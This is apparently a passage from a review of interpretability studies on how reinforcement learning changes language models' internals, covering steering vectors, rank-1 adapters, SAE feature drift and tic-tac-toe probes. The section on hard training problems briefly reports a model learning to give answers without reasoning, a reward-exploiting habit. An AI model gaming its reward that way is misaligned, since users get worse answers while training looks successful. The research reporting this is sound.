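The vectors recovered about 97% of the gain in Qwen and 96% in Llama. However, part of that gain comes from making the output less random. Greedy decoding of the untrained model accounts for 36% of the gain in Qwen and 67% in Llama.

Training a single vector can raise accuracy substantially. Training only the one at Qwen's layer 16 raised accuracy to 40.1%, and training only the last layer's vector raised it to 29.4%. The last-layer vector is easy to interpret because no later layer processes it. It mainly makes "To" more likely as the first word of the response. Starting the untrained model's response with "To" raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the last-layer vector's gain. In Llama, the corresponding word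 was "Step" and the effect was weaker.

A constant vector can't store solutions to thousands of problems, so the skill needed to solve them must already be in the frozen weights. That makes the change small, but its effects can still be complicated. Suppose a frozen unit outputs max(0, x − 3), and the vector adds 2 to x:

| x | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
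| 5 | 2 | 4 |

Adding the same vector can have no effect on a unit for one input, switch it on for another and double its output for a third. Later layers contain thousands of such units. Vectors trained at different layers also seem to work in different ways. As the shift from an early vector passes through the model, it becomes nearly perpendicular to the vectors trained at later layers, so the early vector doesn't simply reproduce their effects.

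These experiments show that a small change to the model is enough to improve accuracy, but ordinary RL may reach similar accuracy by changing the model differently. They also provide little evidence about long reasoning, because Qwen was limited to about 4,000 tokens and the effects the researchers could trace were on opening words, "process" words such as "calculations", and formatting, not on backtracking.

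### Rank-1 adapters

An adapter can respond to its input, which a constant vector cannot. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, trained the smallest possible version of LoRA, a common method that freezes each weight matrix W and trains an addition to it. In a rank-1 adapter, the addition consists of two vectors, a and b:

W′x = Wx + b(aᵀx)

The adapter adds (aᵀx)b to the output, where aᵀx measures how much of the pattern a is present in the input x. If a = (1, −1), the adapter adds 2b for the input (3, 1) and nothing for the input (2, 2).

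Ward and colleagues added one adapter to each of seven matrices in every layer of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The 448 adapters together have less than 0.03% as many parameters as the model. The researchers trained them to imitate 1,000 traces from R1, so this is distillation rather than RL.

| Benchmark | Original model | Rank-1 adapters | All weights trained | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
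| MATH-500 | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

The remaining gap on AIME is three problems out of 30. These results are much better than those of the hybrid models, which recovered little of the gap for distilled models. One reason may be that 448 adapters can learn far more than a few steering vectors. Another may be that the original model was already instruction-tuned and learned less from 1,000 traces than DeepSeek-AI's distilled models learned from 800,000 samples.

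Because each adapter produces one number per token, researchers can check what activates it. One activates on "Wait" and the punctuation around it. But a language model judged only 22% of the adapters to have a single clear meaning, about the same as for ordinary MLP neurons. An SAE trained on all 448 numbers did better, with 62% of its features rated clear.

The adapters in the MLPs matter most. Removing the attention adapters still left the model better than the original, but removing the MLP adapters made it do badly on all three benchmarks and worse than the original on one. Steering with individual adapter directions was inconclusive. Ward and colleagues saw noticeable effects only at more than 50 times the normal activation strength, when the model tended to write "Wait" repeatedly. A direction can therefore be part of a successful change without being useful for steering by itself.

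### The tokens where the two models disagree

A change can also affect only a few tokens. The token-swapping experiments in *Sparse but Critical* showed that replacing a few percent of a base model's tokens can reproduce most of the gain from RL. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, asked which of those tokens matter. They compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a version trained by RL on 120 AIME problems, taking 16 samples per problem with a cap of 8,192 tokens.

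In their main test, the base model writes the text, but wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differ, the RL-trained model's choice replaces the base model's. This affects about 4% of tokens. Other tests used only part of this procedure:

| Condition | Accuracy | Share of the RL gain |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 0% |
| Response starts with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| "Alright", then the base model's top choice where the models differ | 14.7% | 51% |
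| RL-trained model's choice where the models differ | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| RL-trained model | 19.3% | 100% |

One opening word recovers a third of the gain, similar to the effect of "To" in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The third row controls for randomness by making the base model use its own most likely token at the same positions. This adds only 1.5 points, so most of the later gain depends on which token the RL-trained model ranks highest.

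The RL-trained model's most visible habit was writing "Wait", which it did about 5.7 times per response, compared with 0.3 for the base model. Forcing the base model to write it more often did not help. When a fixed rule inserted "Wait" after certain formulas, accuracy fell to 4.5%. In another test, the researchers forced "Wait" whenever it was among the base model's five most likely tokens, and all 282 responses with six or more insertions were wrong. The word seems to help only in the right places, or only alongside the other changes from training.

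In 38 correct responses to problems that the base model always failed, Zhang and colleagues counted 9,099 replacements that altered the text, or about 240 per response. The phrase "a few decisions" in the paper's title understates this number. Three-quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording, while openings and pause words such as "Wait" made up 2.1%. Many may have been harmless paraphrases, but the tests don't show which ones were needed. The replacements nearly doubled the average response length, from 3,248 tokens to 6,217.

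With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solved 61.6% of the problems at least once, compared with 61.4% for the RL-trained model and 67.5% for the mixture of the two. This suggests that RL mainly makes the model more likely to produce good solutions it could already find. But AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also caution that the mixture's higher score doesn't show that RL created new lines of reasoning.

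### One dictionary for every checkpoint

To see what changes internally, researchers need to follow the same features through training. Separate SAEs won't do, because feature 100 in one has no relation to feature 100 in another. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, therefore trained one SAE on activations pooled from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and its RL checkpoints. They then froze this dictionary and measured each feature's drift:

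drift = mean activation after RL − mean activation before RL

The main run had 13 checkpoints, from step 0 to 600. Most of the drift occurred in about ten of the 12,288 features, and the drift was largest near the model's output. RL strengthened features for arithmetic operators, mathematical formatting and breaks between steps, and weakened features for the objects and units in a problem.

The researchers next added the directions of the strengthened features to the original model. They scored its answers by strict accuracy, which requires the right answer inside the required tags, and by lenient accuracy, which ignores the tags.

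| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Answers in tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Original with steering | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After RL | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

Du and colleagues report that steering recovers around 80% of RL's gain, but in these detailed results the steered model slightly exceeds the RL-trained one. Either way, the gain is mostly in formatting. The original model already solved more than a quarter of the problems but rarely put its answers in tags. The differences in lenient accuracy are within the margin of error. In one example, both models correctly answered 7, but only the RL-trained model tagged it.

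Steering near the last layer suits this kind of change because the added vector can directly make formatting tokens more likely. Prompting can have a similar effect. In a separate evaluation on GSM8K, adding worked examples to the prompt raised the original model's score from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the RL-trained model's 76.0%. On MATH-500, examples raised the score only from 36.0% to 45.2%, well short of the RL-trained model's 61.4%.

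Another 2,000 steps of training did improve the reasoning, raising lenient accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%. Du and colleagues also found a set of features needed for arithmetic. Removing them from the RL-trained model lowered its GSM8K accuracy from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing formatting features changed it by less than one point. Steering could reproduce the formatting, but activating the arithmetic features in the original model recovered only about 6 of the 34 points gained through RL. These features stayed active as the RL-trained model wrote but faded in the original model.

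The dictionary accounts for only about half of the variation in the activations, and the drift measurements come from the last token of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning. Du and colleagues describe a synthetic benchmark, with target features known in advance, for testing whether RL can create new features, but they report no results from it. Their evidence that RL mostly draws on existing abilities therefore doesn't rule out new features.

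### Features that appear during training

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (May 2026) reports 13 features that seem to be new. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with RL for 58 steps, fitted a dictionary of 24,576 features to the final model, and then applied it to 29 checkpoints, starting at step 2.

The researchers ranked features by ReasonScore, which Galichin and colleagues used to find features active around reasoning words. The 13 features scored near zero in the first five checkpoints and clearly above zero in the last five. One responds to the phrase that introduces a final answer, another to "we can write" before an equation, and a third to openings such as "Identify the condition". The researchers conclude that RL built these features from scratch.

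However, an active feature can also have a ReasonScore near zero if it is equally active near reasoning words and elsewhere. Such a feature could be active from the start and later become concentrated around reasoning words.

The comparison also leaves out the original model, although two steps of RL probably changed it little. A bigger problem is that a feature for a phrase will be more active in a model that writes the phrase more often. To test whether the feature itself changed or the model only writes the phrase more, researchers could run the original model on the final model's text and check whether the feature activates.

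Even if the features are new, they may not improve reasoning. The researchers also trained separate models on easy, medium and hard problems, and counted features whose scores rose in only one of them:

| Training problems | Features that rose only here | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | | 30.9% |
| Easy | 5 | 33.6% |
| Medium | 4 | 38.1% |
| Hard | 35 | 31.9% |

Training on hard problems produced by far the most apparently new features but almost no gain in accuracy. Many of the features this training strengthened responded to surface details, such as the letters that name points in geometry. Training on hard problems can also reward bad habits. One model trained on a single hard problem learned to answer without reasoning. Its average response shrank from 511 tokens to 46, and its MATH-500 accuracy fell from 65.0% to 48.4%.

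### Whether a dictionary can register something new

Whether a feature looks new depends partly on which model the dictionary describes:

| Dictionary fitted to | If RL creates a feature | If RL changes an existing feature |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | No entry for it, so it goes unexplained or looks like a mix of old features | It may seem to weaken or disappear |
| The final model | It can have its own entry | It may read as zero early on and look new |
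| Both models | It can have its own entry if it is common enough | One entry can follow it if its direction stays similar |

The May study used a dictionary of the second kind. Suppose an entry is nonzero only when an activation extends at least 2 units along the entry's direction. If the original model represents the same concept with a strength of 3 but in a direction 50 degrees away, the activation extends only 3 × cos 50° ≈ 1.9 units, so the entry is zero. In this case, the original model already had the concept, and training only rotated its direction.

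Pooling activations, as Du and colleagues did, reduces this problem. But their dictionary would have missed several of the 13 features, because the phrases those features respond to appear in the written solution, not at the end of the prompt. The two studies also used different models and layers, so they don't directly contradict each other. Both found changes in how a model formats its solution and announces its answer. One study interpreted these changes as existing features becoming stronger, and the other interpreted them as new features.

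*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) used a single crosscoder to compare a base model, a version fine-tuned on examples, and a version trained by RL. Fine-tuning produced many features that belonged mainly to the fine-tuned model, while RL produced far fewer such features and mostly changed the strength of features the models shared. This result would be compatible with a small number of new features, such as 13 out of 24,576.

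A crosscoder can also reserve entries for each model, as *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) does. These entries can represent a new feature, but training tends to fill them with whatever helps reconstruct that model's activations, which could include old features that RL rotated or strengthened. Finding a feature there therefore doesn't prove that it is new, but it is a reason to test the original model for it.

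### Prompt cues and strategy in tic-tac-toe

In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) tested the original model directly. They used RL to train three small models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters to play tic-tac-toe. The game has only 5,478 legal positions, so they could label every board with its best moves and properties such as whose turn it is.

They passed activations through SAEs, reduced the result to two dimensions, and measured how clearly each property separated the boards along the main axis. Higher values mean clearer separation. These are the results for the middle of Qwen2.5-1.5B:

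| Property | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Whose turn it is | 5,285 | 316 |
| Stage of the game | 274 | 2,330 |
| Strategic situation, such as a move that must be blocked | 82 | 194 |
| Symmetry group of the board | 26 | 12 |

RL makes the stage of the game more than eight times as prominent, but it doesn't create that information. When Nagar and Tan trained probes on the raw activations, the probes identified the stage perfectly both before and after RL. In this case, at least, a property that looked weak early in training was already present. Probes for strategy and symmetry were less accurate, and RL hardly changed their scores.

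Prominence was also a poor guide to what the model used. The researchers took 100 pairs of similar boards with different best moves and replaced the activation for one board with the other's. When they did this at layer 25 of 28, the model chose the other board's best move in 66 pairs, compared with 10 without the replacement. Replacing the activation at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect, so the change in the middle layers doesn't seem to determine the move.

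Nagar and Tan conclude that RL taught the models to make better use of cues in the prompt, not to reason about strategy. Some of the models' behavior supports this. For the best model, accuracy fell from 73% to 44% when the board appeared as a text diagram instead of a description. The models also chose matching moves on rotated or mirrored boards only a little more than half the time.

But knowing the turn and the stage of the game isn't enough to choose a good move. On boards with at least five legal moves, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose a best move 63.6% of the time, compared with 39.2% for random legal moves. The models did about as well when training excluded every rotated and mirrored version of the test boards, which makes simple recall less likely. The models may work out some of the strategy while writing their reasoning. Nagar and Tan, like Du and colleagues, measured features at the last token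 of the prompt, so they would have missed any that form later.
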